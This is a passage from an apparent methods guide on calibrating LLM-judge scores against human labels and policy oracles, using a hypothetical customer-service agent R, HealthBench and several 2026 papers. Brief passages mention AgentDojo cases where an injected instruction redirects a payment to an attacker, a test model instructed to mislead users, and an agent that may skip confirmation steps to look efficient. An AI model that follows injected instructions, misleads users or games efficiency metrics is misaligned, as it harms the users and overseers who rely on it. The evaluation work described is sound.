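The two estimates differ in how they treat the 2-point increase in the judge model's pass rate, from 80% on the labelled transcripts to 82% on the new ones. Both start from 73%, the share of labelled transcripts that people accepted. Prediction-powered inference adds the 2 points unchanged. The other formula divides them by 0.563, because the pass rate rises by only 0.563 points for every point by which true compliance rises, and so adds 3.6 points.

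A tuned version of prediction-powered inference, called PPI++, multiplies the 2 points by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. People accepted 139 of the 160 transcripts that the judge model passed (0.869) and 7 of the 40 that it rejected (0.175). The factor is the difference between these rates times the unlabelled share of all 2,200 transcripts:

(0.869 − 0.175) × 2,000 / 2,200 = 0.63.

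This adds 1.3 points and gives 74.3%.

| Method | Compliance of R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model, uncorrected | 82% | 80% to 84% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 73% | 67% to 79% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 76.6% | 69% to 85% |
| Prediction-powered | 75% | 70% to 80% |
| PPI++ | 74.3% | 69% to 79% |

The method based on sensitivity and specificity gives a wider interval than the human labels alone, so a team using it here would have been better off ignoring the judge model.

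The method can still be the right choice, because it makes a different assumption. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge model is too generous by the same amount on labelled and unlabelled transcripts. That is reasonable if the team drew the labelled ones at random from the same trial, as it did here. The formula with sensitivity and specificity assumes only that the judge model's error rates on compliant transcripts and on violations have each stayed the same, even if violations have become more or less common.

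Suppose R's developer releases a bad update and compliance falls to 50%. The judge model will then pass about 67%. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity recovers the 50%, but prediction-powered inference subtracts its 7 points and gives 60%. If the update also makes violations harder to spot, both methods will be wrong, and the team will need new labels.

### How well the corrections work

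Lee and colleagues tested their method in simulations with a judge model that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. They ran 10,000 simulations for each of 21 true accuracies, each with 1,000 test cases and 200 labelled cases. The uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

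They also calculated when the judge model makes the estimate more precise than the human labels alone would. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the number of automatic verdicts is unlimited, both must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the judge model helps only if the true rate lies between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judge models they tried on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

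Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity formula in large samples whenever the judge model is imperfect and the labelled cases are a random sample. In simulations with 2,000 cases, of which people had labelled 1% to 10%, the PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. When the judge model was right only 60% of the time, the sensitivity formula's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

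Chen and colleagues took real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models and labelled a random 10% of each set. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with sensitivity and specificity. Each labelled sample contained only 41 to 49 votes, but a textbook interval from those votes alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judge models seem to have added little or nothing.

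Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, asks when people shouldn't trust even a corrected score. As a warning sign, he uses Youden's J, which is

sensitivity + specificity − 1.

J is 1 for a perfect judge model and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For R, J is 0.563, which is the divisor used earlier for the extra 2 points. As J approaches 0, dividing by it magnifies every small error, whereas PPI++ gradually reverts to the human labels.

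The danger is greater when researchers reuse one model's calibration for another. Fiedler shows this with biology questions on which Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge model, J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The uncorrected scores put Gemma 13 points behind, and the shared correction made the error worse, putting it 33 points behind with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

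These papers disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Lee and colleagues prefer sensitivity and specificity because labelled cases often come from an older or different collection. Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ because they assume a random sample from the same collection, as in R's trial. Fiedler considers PPI++ with separate labels the most dependable choice only if J is reasonably high. He asks researchers to report the correction they used, the number of labels, sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, and which sources of random variation the final interval accounts for. If these figures look bad, he wants researchers to weaken the claim rather than search for the method that gives the most favourable result.

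### HealthBench: physicians and their automatic grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is an example of human labels that were made with care but still leave questions open. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for judging a model's reply, each worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, a reply might earn 10 points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, earn 5 for asking when the pain began, and lose 8 for recommending an unsafe drug. A reply that did all three would total 7 points.

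A judge model, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. To check its decisions, OpenAI had physicians make the same yes-or-no judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas count 60,896 of these judgements on 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between GPT-4.1 and physicians and among physicians.

OpenAI also reports a macro F1 score of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. For each verdict, F1 is

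2 × (cases where both sides give that verdict) / (times one side gives it + times the other side gives it),

and macro F1 is the average over the two verdicts. In the compliance table, F1 is 2 × 139 / (160 + 146) = 0.91 for accepting and 2 × 33 / (40 + 54) = 0.70 for rejecting, so macro F1 is 0.81. It is harder to raise than plain agreement because the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one.

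Borgohain and Mariathas think that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 mostly reflects the limits of the human labels rather than a weakness of the model. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and no grader can agree with both sides of a disagreement. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that HealthBench scores are free of bias. If GPT-4.1 mostly errs by giving credit too easily, it could match the physicians' level of agreement and still inflate every model's score. Sensitivity and specificity would reveal this bias, which macro F1 doesn't show.

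Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of disagreement. Differences between physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was unclear, compared with 13.4% of cases where medicine had no clear answer and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty.

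So it is worth giving raters the missing facts before asking for more opinions. But this won't solve most of the problem, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The check also doesn't test the weights. Physicians judged whether replies met the criteria, but their judgements can't show whether calling an ambulance should earn twice as many points as asking a useful question. HealthBench's total is therefore still partly heuristic, even though experts contributed to every part of it.

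An average can also hide the cases that matter most. The survey reports that models' performance on HealthBench fell by a third in the worst cases and that their handling of emergencies remained unreliable. Physicians disagreed on 25.8% of the cases about emergency referrals and 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty, so a grader may also do better on some themes than others. The customer-service team should calculate separate error rates for refunds and for questions about orders, if it has enough labels for each.

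### Are people good enough to calibrate against?

Human ratings are arguably proxies too. A rater may accept a long, polite and confident reply more readily than a curt one that did the same thing. Correcting a judge model towards such ratings would only reproduce the raters' bias in the score. If the judge model also favours long replies, it will agree with the raters because of this shared bias, and the agreement will look like accuracy. None of the formulas can detect this, because they all treat the human labels as correct.

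The objection is correct, but the team can measure the problem. It could take 100 transcripts and have someone make R's messages longer and warmer without changing what R did. Each rater would see only one version of any transcript. If raters accepted 80% of the longer versions and 65% of the originals, chance would not easily explain the difference, and it could not come from compliance. When length affects a judge model, Lee and colleagues suggest calculating its error rates separately for short and long replies as a partial remedy, but that doesn't help if length affects the raters too.

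When raters judge helpfulness, length can be relevant because a fuller explanation may be better, though Guerdan and colleagues point out that raters can reasonably disagree about this. For compliance, the team can keep style largely out of the decision by asking about facts. Style is much less likely to affect the answer to "Did the agent issue a refund above the limit?" than the answer to "Did the agent behave properly?"

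People also contradict themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same biopsies twice and repeated their diagnosis in only 53% of cases with atypical cells, which are hard to classify. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the physicians' disagreement comes from individual inconsistency. The team can measure its own raters' consistency by mixing 20 repeated transcripts in with the rest.

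Consistent raters can still miss violations. If staff miss one violation in ten and never reject a compliant transcript, the sample contained 60 violations, of which they found 54, and compliance was 70% instead of 73%. The shop can look for missed violations in records that don't depend on anyone's reading of a transcript, such as refunds that the accounts department later had to recover. Until then, the team should say that staff would find no broken rule in about 75% of R's conversations, rather than that R follows the rules in 75% of them.

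## Calibrating against policy-oracle labels

The customer-service team's human labels show what staff would accept, but the team could also apply the shop's written rules directly to each conversation. To do that, it needs a policy oracle, which applies one written policy to a case and returns the label that evaluators treat as correct. The oracle can be a rule engine, a check of the environment, an expert panel or a prompted model. Despite the name, it can be wrong. "Policy" here means written rules, not the system's own behaviour as in reinforcement learning.

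Asking raters whether R refunded more than £50 without approval, rather than whether it behaved acceptably, helps keep the agent's style from swaying them. Their answers should also be more consistent, because people who care about different things can still agree on an amount. *SAGE* (Le, Lu et al., 2026) gives an example from LinkedIn's job search, in which a search for "entry level data analyst" returns a job that asks for up to two years' experience but never uses the words "entry level". Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is a good result, but once a written policy settles the matter, graders only have to read the advertisement.

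This advantage is plausible, but the team should check it by asking the same raters both questions about the same 50 transcripts. If the raters agree no more often about the rules than about acceptability, the rules are probably too vague to base an oracle on.

Oracle labels also cover less than human judgement does. They can calibrate a score for rule compliance but not a score for good service, because an agent can follow every rule without helping anyone.

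### Four kinds of policy oracle

| Oracle | What it could decide for the shop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permission engine | Whether a refund exceeded the limit | The code differs from the rule, or the log lacks a fact |
| Check of the final state or required tools | Whether the agent refunded the right order | It misses anything that leaves no trace in the records |
| Judge model given the rules | Whether the agent told a customer about someone else's order | Its verdict can depend on how the rules are worded |
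| Expert panel | Whether the agent gave a proper reason for a refusal | It is slow, and its members can overlook facts |

A permission engine is a program that compares an action with a list of rights and conditions. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, give a general definition for agents that act through tools, meaning functions such as "issue a refund". An action breaks the policy if at least one of these is true:

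- The policy does not permit the tool.
- The action uses a resource, such as a customer's record, that the policy does not permit.
- The action fails a condition that applies to it, such as a limit on the amount.

An engine gives the same answer every time, and anyone can see which condition failed. But it applies the rule as coded. One of Shang and colleagues' rules requires "dual approval" for large amounts, but the program checks only that an approval field has been filled in, not that two people approved.

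A test can be bad even when its labels are correct. In *Governed Deduction*, Shu and Lin (2026) reused labels from a collection of database queries. An engine had produced the labels by comparing the tables and columns in each query with the rights of the user's role. They built 4,461 pairs, each with one permitted and one denied attempt to run the same query under the same rules. A simple model trained on these pairs labelled 99.19% of the test cases correctly, and a version given only the attempt, without the rules, scored 100%. The permitted role was always called User_1, so the models could label the attempts from the name alone. After Shu and Lin shuffled the names, both models scored 50%, while a program that applied the rules still scored 100%.

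The customer-service team could make the same mistake if nearly all the breaches in its sample were refunds, because a judge model could then look accurate by rejecting refunds. To check for this, the team can run the judge once without the rules. If the judge does just as well, the sample doesn't test whether it can apply the rules.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, rely on checks of the environment. They took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether attackers can misdirect agents, and labelled possible actions by whether the task needs them. In one task, an agent has to read a landlord's notice and raise the monthly rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. They labelled that change "allow" and redirecting another payment to an attacker's account "deny", although both actions use the same tool. AgentDojo can confirm both labels because it checks whether the rent is right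 at the end and whether the attack succeeded.

AgentDojo can't confirm most of the other labels. Reaching the goal doesn't show that an extra action was forbidden, so the goal check can never confirm a "deny". Neither check can confirm a label for a read, because reading a file changes nothing that either one tests. Sharma and colleagues therefore record whether AgentDojo validated each label or they only asserted it based on how they constructed the case. AgentDojo validated 2,822 of 10,471 labels, or 27.0%. The asserted labels may well be right, but readers can now see how many depend on the researchers' own reasoning. The shop's team should keep the same record. Its accounts can confirm that R refunded £60, but not that R had no reason to open another customer's file first.

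A judge model can apply rules about what an agent said, which the other automatic oracles mostly can't. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) had GPT-5-Nano apply a written safety policy to two datasets with human labels. Kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.838 on the first dataset (16,422 items) and 0.766 on the second (11,708 items). Plain agreement was slightly higher on the second, at 93.0% compared with 92.0%. Its kappa was lower because more agreement was expected by chance, about 70% compared with 50%, as implied by the reported figures. The human annotators probably worked from other guidelines, so some of the disagreements may come from different rules rather than mistakes.

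Shang and colleagues compared a judge model with a rule checker on 3,311 records. The checker reached a verdict on 3,036 of them, and the judge model agreed on 93.7% of those. But in 180 of the 191 disagreements, the checker found a breach and the judge model did not. Compliance was 69.5% by the judge model's labels and 63.9% by the checker's. Nobody has settled all these disagreements, so it isn't clear which figure is more accurate.

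Expert panels are most useful when a rule needs interpretation. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese safety benchmark whose policy counts a faithful translation of harmful content as unsafe, because it passes the harmful meaning on to the user. The same material can count as safe in a response that criticises it or analyses the risk. Several models labelled the 37,660 responses, and three safety experts then audited samples blind. Because the policy is not public, outsiders can check how well a judge model matches the labels but not whether the labels follow the policy.

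The team doesn't have to use one oracle for everything. An engine can check refund limits while a judge model checks what the agent told customers. However, errors add up when a conversation has to pass every check. If five checks each wrongly reject 2% of compliant conversations, and do so independently, together they reject

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

Shang and colleagues ran into this problem with a model they had trained to block breaches. They tested it on records with about 15 actions each, where a single false alarm flagged the whole record. The model wrongly flagged 12 of the 18 compliant records.

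### When the rules are reworded

If the shop's lawyer tidies up the rules without changing what they require, a judge model's verdicts should stay the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* by keeping agents' recorded actions fixed and changing only the safety policy. They rearranged sentences, replaced phrases such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewording preserved six things, including the scope of the policy, its exceptions and the burden of proof.

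Judge models sometimes change their verdicts even when they get the same prompt again. Weng and colleagues measured this noise by rerunning the original prompt, and subtracted it:

excess changes = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change on a rerun.

They also compared a strict version of the policy with a lenient one, where verdicts should change. The last column of the table shows the share of verdicts that changed, uncorrected for noise.

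| Judge model | Sentences rearranged | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Rerun noise | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 6.8% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 5.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 6.3% | 59.0% |

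Moving the exceptions did the most damage for three of the four smaller models. Weng and colleagues give DeepSeek's 9.1% as the largest effect of a harmless rewording, but their results include 10.4% for Gemini.

They conclude that judge models react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones, which seems too harsh. Switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as any harmless rewording did, and all but one of those 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should, so the policy's content does affect the verdicts. But an oracle that changes 9% of its labels because someone moved a paragraph is a poor standard for comparing agents whose scores differ by one or two points. Those changes move the compliance rate by 9 points if they all go in one direction but leave it the same if they go equally in both, so a stable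 rate doesn't show that the labels are stable.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model tested, showed no excess changes, which is encouraging, but the result for one policy may not hold for another. Under a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the steadiest of the four smaller models to the least steady. The team therefore has to test its own rules by writing them in three equivalent ways and running each version several times on the labelled transcripts.

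### Checking the oracle

Before collecting labels, the team should fix the policy version. If the shop lowers its refund limit from £50 to £40 during the trial, a £45 refund that complied before the change would break the rules after it. With each label, the team should record the policy version that applied on the day of the conversation and the version of the engine or judge model. It should keep these details out of the judge model's prompt. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details such as version numbers and audit dates to a policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, though part of this may be noise.

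The team next writes boundary cases, which are close to each limit, and agrees on the right answers before it runs the oracle. For a £50 limit, these might include refunds of £49.99, £50.00 and £50.01, and two £30 refunds on the same order. Rules about times need boundary cases too. One of Shang and colleagues' example rules forbids transfers between 21:00 and 05:00, which a careless program could get wrong because the period crosses midnight. If people who know the rules can't agree on the answer to a boundary case, the rule itself is unclear and a better program won't fix it.

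The team then needs an audit by people who can't see the oracle's labels. Shang and colleagues had one reviewer label 100 episodes from their test set this way, and the reviewer agreed with the existing labels on 98, for a kappa of 0.96. The other two had been labeled "violation", but the reviewer found none, and nobody has settled which label is right in those cases.

The 98% is hard to interpret because Shang and colleagues had already removed many of the difficult cases. They started with 2,160 episodes and kept the 1,517 on which the rule checker reached a definite verdict. A person then checked the judge model's label for each of these and discarded the episodes whose labels failed. After this check and balancing the numbers of violating and compliant episodes, 1,374 remained.

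As a simpler example of such filtering, suppose an oracle labels 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A reviewer finds 80 of its 100 mistakes and throws those cases out. Of the 920 cases left, 900 have the right label, so a later audit will find about 98% agreement, even though the oracle still gets one case in ten wrong.

Nobody knows how many of the labels for the 786 missing episodes would have passed the audit. If all were wrong, agreement over the original 2,160 would be about 62%, and if all were right, it would be about 99%. Discarding doubtful cases is a reasonable way to build a trustworthy test set, and Shang and colleagues say that their results apply only to cases that passed the review. But the shop wants to know how often the oracle is right about R's ordinary conversations, so its team should audit a random sample before removing anything.

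The oracle also needs an "undetermined" label for cases that the rules or the records can't settle. Yang and colleagues use "disputed" for this. The rule checker in AgentPolicyForge returned "unknown" for 275 of the 3,311 records, or 8.3%. The judge model labeled 46.9% of these as violations, compared with 30.5% of the others. Going by those labels, dropping the unknown cases would overstate the agents' compliance by about 1.4 points. The team should instead report how many cases are undetermined and give compliance as a range, as it can for doubtful human labels.

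### Why a stricter oracle may not be a better one

Liu and colleagues studied systems that answer questions by writing database queries. The usual test runs the system's query and a reference query on one database, and counts the answer as correct if the results match. Different queries can return the same results by luck. For example, a search for customers who spent over £100 returns the same list as a search for those who spent over £90 if nobody spent an amount in between. A stricter test runs both queries on several databases designed to expose such differences.

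In Liu, Qiao and colleagues' *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), the choice between two tests changed which confidence score looked best. A system wrote 50 queries for each question and used one of the tests to group those that gave the same results. The system was more confident in its answer when one group was much larger than the others. In all 16 comparisons, a confidence score looked better when its labels came from the same test that had formed its groups.

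Liu and colleagues measured the quality of a score by the probability that it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. For two systems, they also had database experts label the answers without seeing either test's results. When the stricter test supplied the labels, the score built on that test led by about nine percentage points on both systems. When the experts supplied them, it led by 7.0 points on one system and by 1.5 on the other, and the true lead on that second system could be zero.

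The stricter test also made many mistakes. The experts judged that only about 37% of the answers it rejected were wrong, and that 15% to 18% of those it accepted were wrong too. Where the two experts agreed, each test matched their verdict on only 74% to 80% of answers. An AI-assisted review attributed most of the rejections to vague questions, unrealistic test data or suspected faults in the reference queries.

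Fitting a score to an oracle can even make the score agree less with people. Sandoval and Topcu added a small correction to three safety classifiers to make them match the judge model's labels more often. Agreement with the judge model rose in all six combinations of classifier and dataset. Agreement with the human labels rose in four and fell in two, once from 98.7% to 95.7%. The judge model itself agreed with people on only 93.0% of that dataset, so a classifier that copied it perfectly would have fallen to 93.0%. The 98.7% was unusually high, though, because the classifier had been trained on similar data.

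The customer-service team will face this problem if it writes one judge model's instructions from the engine's rules and another's from staff-labelled examples. Labels from either source will tend to favour the judge model whose instructions came from that source. A fair comparison needs fresh labels from people who supplied neither set of instructions.

### Thirty disagreements about R

Suppose the team builds an oracle from the shop's rules and runs it on the same 200 transcripts that staff have labelled.

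| | Oracle permits | Oracle forbids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 134 | 12 | 146 |
| People reject | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

The oracle's and the staff's labels differ on 30 transcripts, even though the oracle's pass rate is 76% and the staff's is 73%. The pass rates are close because 12 disagreements in one direction offset most of the 18 in the other.

To find out what went wrong, the team asks two people who know the rules, and who produced neither set of labels, to examine the 30 transcripts. They don't see which label came from the oracle. They work through three questions:

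1. What happened? They compare the transcript with the shop's records.
2. Do the rules give one answer for those facts? If the two reviewers still read the rule differently after discussing it, the rule is ambiguous.
3. Which label matches that answer? The two labels are opposites, so exactly one of them does. If it is the staff's label, the oracle made an error. If it is the oracle's, the team shows the raters the rule and the facts. Raters who change their minds had made an error, and raters who don't think the rule is wrong.

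The reviewers might sort the 30 transcripts like this:

| Cause | People accept, oracle forbids | People reject, oracle permits | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle error | 3 | 7 | Corrects the label and repairs the oracle |
| Rater error | 4 | 2 | Corrects the label and improves the guide |
| Ambiguous rule | 2 | 4 | Marks the case undetermined and asks the shop to decide |
| Rule that people think wrong | 3 | 5 | Keeps both labels and tells whoever is responsible for the rule |

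In one case, the oracle wrongly permitted a conversation in which R read out another customer's address, because it checked refunds but not messages. In another, the raters were wrong because they overlooked the earlier of two £30 refunds on the same order. Staff had already settled the doubtful cases they noticed, but programming the rules revealed that nobody had said whether the £50 limit includes delivery charges.

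In the eight cases in the last row, both labels are correct, but they answer different questions. The team had asked whether R followed the rules, but the raters judged whether it had treated the customer properly. R once refunded £52 for a broken kettle, which was over the limit, but any member of staff would have done the same. In another case, it refused a refund because 31 days had passed since the purchase, although the parcel had arrived only two days earlier. The rules allowed the refusal, but staff thought it was unfair.

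After the corrections, R followed the written rules in 144 transcripts and broke them in 50, with 6 undetermined, so compliance is between 72% and 75%. Staff found its conduct acceptable in 142 and unacceptable in 52, with the same 6 undetermined, so acceptability is between 71% and 74%. The two ranges differ by only one percentage point at each end, even though the shop and its staff disagree about eight customers.

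Le and colleagues describe similar disputes at LinkedIn, where experts wrote a policy for judging search results and labelled a few hundred examples. The judge model sometimes found evidence in long documents that the experts had missed. In other cases the policy was unclear or required a grade the experts thought was wrong, and the product team then met to debate the rule. Over four rounds of corrections, kappa between the judge model and the experts' labels rose from 0.67 to 0.77. Some of this rise was automatic, because correcting an expert's label to match the judge model's turns a disagreement into an agreement.

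For the same reason, the shop's reviewers should read not just the disagreements but also a random 30 of the 170 transcripts where the oracle and the staff agree, since both can be wrong about the same transcript. Even if the reviewers found no mistakes in those 30, up to about one in ten of the 170 could still have the wrong label.

Averaging the two original sets of labels would give R a compliance rate of 74.5%, but this figure can't be used to answer either question. R would get half a point for reading out a stranger's address, which is plainly a breach, and the same for the £52 refund, which staff would defend but the rules forbid. Counting the oracle as one more rater would be no better, because three members of staff would outvote it even when they had misread the amount.

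Like the choice of raters, the choice of labels depends on the claim. The corrected oracle labels suit a claim about rule-following, and the corrected staff labels suit a claim about conduct that staff would approve of. Both rates can be published, along with the eight cases on which the labels differ.

The shop may then decide that some of its rules are wrong, but it should decide this without looking at which agents would benefit. If it raises the limit to £55 for broken goods, a £52 refund for a kettle will comply with the new rules, but R's refund still counts as a breach in the results for the old ones.

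## Fitting the score to labels and checking it on new systems

The customer-service team now has people labelling conversations, so it can fit its weights to those labels and replace the untested 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Three agents were far too few to fit weights to, but each of the 300 benchmark transcripts counts as a separate case. Because all 300 come from agents P, Q and R, the team must also check whether the fitted weights work for an agent whose transcripts weren't used in the fitting.

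### Choosing the label

A fitted score predicts whatever label it was fitted to. If the team uses the policy oracle's labels for rule-following, nearly all the weight will go to compliance, which already measures rule-following, and the team will learn nothing about how compliance compares with completion. The team needs a label for good service as a whole, such as whether experienced staff find the conversation acceptable.

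Even then, one set of weights may not suit everyone. *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction* (2025) found that the people who judged its 3D models fell into at least two groups with different preferences. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) fits a separate composite to each quality that people rated, because the same metric could track one quality well and another badly. If the shop's fraud staff and complaints staff want different things, the team should fit a separate composite for each group.

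Fitting weights to people's opinions is an old idea. In *PARADISE*, a 1997 framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, evaluators survey users about their satisfaction, then use regression to find the weights that best predict it from task success and measures of effort such as dialogue length. They can then use those weights to predict satisfaction without another survey. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, such a formula accounted for 55% of the variation in users' satisfaction.

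### Three methods on the same labels

Suppose that in each of the 300 conversations, the agent resolved the request, followed the rules, or did both. Staff accept 90% of the conversations in which it did both, 60% of those in which it only followed the rules, and 30% of those in which it only resolved the request.

**Regression** looks for the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible:

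sum over all cases of (label − b − w₁ × completion − w₂ × compliance − w₃ × efficiency)².

The label is 1 if staff accept the conversation and 0 if they don't. The team also rules out negative weights, because a chance pattern in a small sample could otherwise penalise agents for doing something well. Fitting the score to these labels gives b = 0 and weights of 0.30 for completion, 0.60 for compliance and 0 for efficiency. Compliance counts twice as much as completion, as it did when reviewers stated their trade-offs directly. If the two results had differed, the team would have needed to find out why people's judgements didn't match their stated trade-offs.

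The regression is worth running once without the constraint. If efficiency then gets a small negative weight, this could be chance, but it could also mean that the agent skipped the confirmation step in the quickest conversations. Setting the weight to zero stops the score from rewarding this, but the team would still want to know whether the agent is skipping the step.

Regression needs a label for each case and, by Dawes's estimate, at least 15 to 20 cases per component. More cautious forms of regression are available when there are fewer labels. *AutoMetrics* (2025) standardises its metrics and uses partial least squares, which in its simplest form weights each metric in proportion to its correlation with the labels. Chance variation in the data affects these weights less than those from ordinary regression, but the method doesn't correct for two metrics that measure the same thing.

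**A model of pairwise preferences** uses a different kind of label. Staff see two conversations about the same request and say which is better. The model assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = w₁ × (difference in completion) + w₂ × (difference in compliance) + w₃ × (difference in efficiency).

Suppose efficiency doesn't matter, and 70% of the time staff prefer a conversation that only kept the rules to one that only resolved the request. Then w₂ − w₁ = log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. If 75% of the time they prefer a conversation that did both to one that only kept the rules, then w₁ = log 3 = 1.10, so w₂ = 1.95. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.36 and 0.64.

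Comparisons don't require raters to be equally strict, but they can't show how good an agent is in absolute terms. If every agent became worse by the same amount, the preferences would stay the same.

In *WorldJen*, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) fitted weights this way for AI-generated video. A model that can interpret video scored six video generators on 16 qualities, and seven annotators compared pairs of videos. The researchers fitted non-negative weights to 1,653 votes on 30 prompts and tested them on 1,043 votes on 20 other prompts. The weights correctly predicted 62.6% of the test votes, where guessing would get 50% and the annotators agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. Five qualities got a weight of zero, including whether people looked realistic. The researchers warn against reading much into individual weights, partly because the annotators often disagreed.

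**Isotonic regression** keeps the old formula and fits a curve from the old score to the label. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall. The fitting procedure sorts the cases by old score and, wherever the average label drops from one group to the next, gives both groups the average label of all their cases combined.

With the original weights, a conversation that only kept the rules scores between 0.3 and 0.5, one that only resolved the request scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and one that did both scores at least 0.8. Staff accept 60% of the first kind, 30% of the second and 90% of the third, so the score ranks the first two in the wrong order. The 300 transcripts contain 62 of the first kind and 65 of the second, and the method gives both their combined acceptance rate, about 0.45.

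Isotonic regression can't repair bad weights, because it maps the original scores to new ones along a rising curve. Such a curve can give two conversations the same score, but it can never reverse their order.

| System | Old score | Share that staff accept | Isotonic regression | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.790 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| R | 0.780 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Q | 0.775 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

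The average over all three agents is right, but P's score is about four points too high and Q's is about four points too low. The order of the agents changed because the team applies the curve to each conversation and then averages, which can change the order of the averages even though the conversations stay in the same order. The fitted weights match perfectly only because the invented labels are so tidy.

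Isotonic regression has one clear use, which is to show what the old score's values mean when the score already puts conversations in the right order. It needs labels over the whole range of scores, because its values beyond the lowest and highest labelled scores are guesses. It may also need fewer labels than more ambitious methods. In preliminary tests, *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) found that simple corrections to a judge model's output were competitive when labels were scarce, while a method that adjusts the model's internal representations gained more from extra labels.

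### Beating equal weights

Fitted weights tend to look good on the cases used to fit them, so the team needs to test them on separate cases. It should split the data by request. If P's answer to a request is in the fitting set and Q's answer to the same request is in the test set, the test isn't independent. The team must also compute any rescaling from the fitting set alone.

The fitted score should beat one with equal weights, which needs no fitting and so can't pick up chance patterns. Suppose staff compare pairs of conversations on 300 new requests, and the two sets of weights predict different winners in 45 of them. Only those 45 affect which set is more accurate. If the fitted weights are right in 30 and equal weights in 15, the gain is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4, and the team can adopt the fitted weights. If the split is 26 to 19, the gain is about 2 points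 and could easily be luck, so the team should use equal weights.

Inbasekar and colleagues compare their 62.6% with guessing, not with the result from equal weights. Their fitted score and the plain averages they report for the same 20 prompts both put the six generators in the same order as the main evaluation by the video-scoring model, so the fitted weights did not change the ranking.

More complicated methods should also have to beat simple ones. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) compared three learned metrics with a ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights. In 18 comparisons, the ridge regression was significantly better in eight and significantly worse in one. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a method that learned how to assemble a jury of judge models beat a fixed jury on one unfamiliar collection of summaries, with a rank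 correlation of 0.70 against 0.64. It lost on another collection, 0.63 to 0.68, so the conclusion from a single held-out set would have depended on which set was used.

The size of the gain is easier to judge on a scale readers understand. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) scores a metric 0 if it predicts the human consensus no better than a trivial baseline, and 1 if it agrees with the consensus as well as a single annotator does.

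### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran the largest test of isotonic regression for this purpose in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They had five systems answer each of 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The systems were Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model told to confuse and mislead the user.

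GPT-4.1 nano, the cheap judge model, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, each rated every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg and Narayan treated GPT-5's ratings as correct. They used some of them to fit a curve that predicts GPT-5's rating from GPT-4.1 nano's, then checked the results against the rest.

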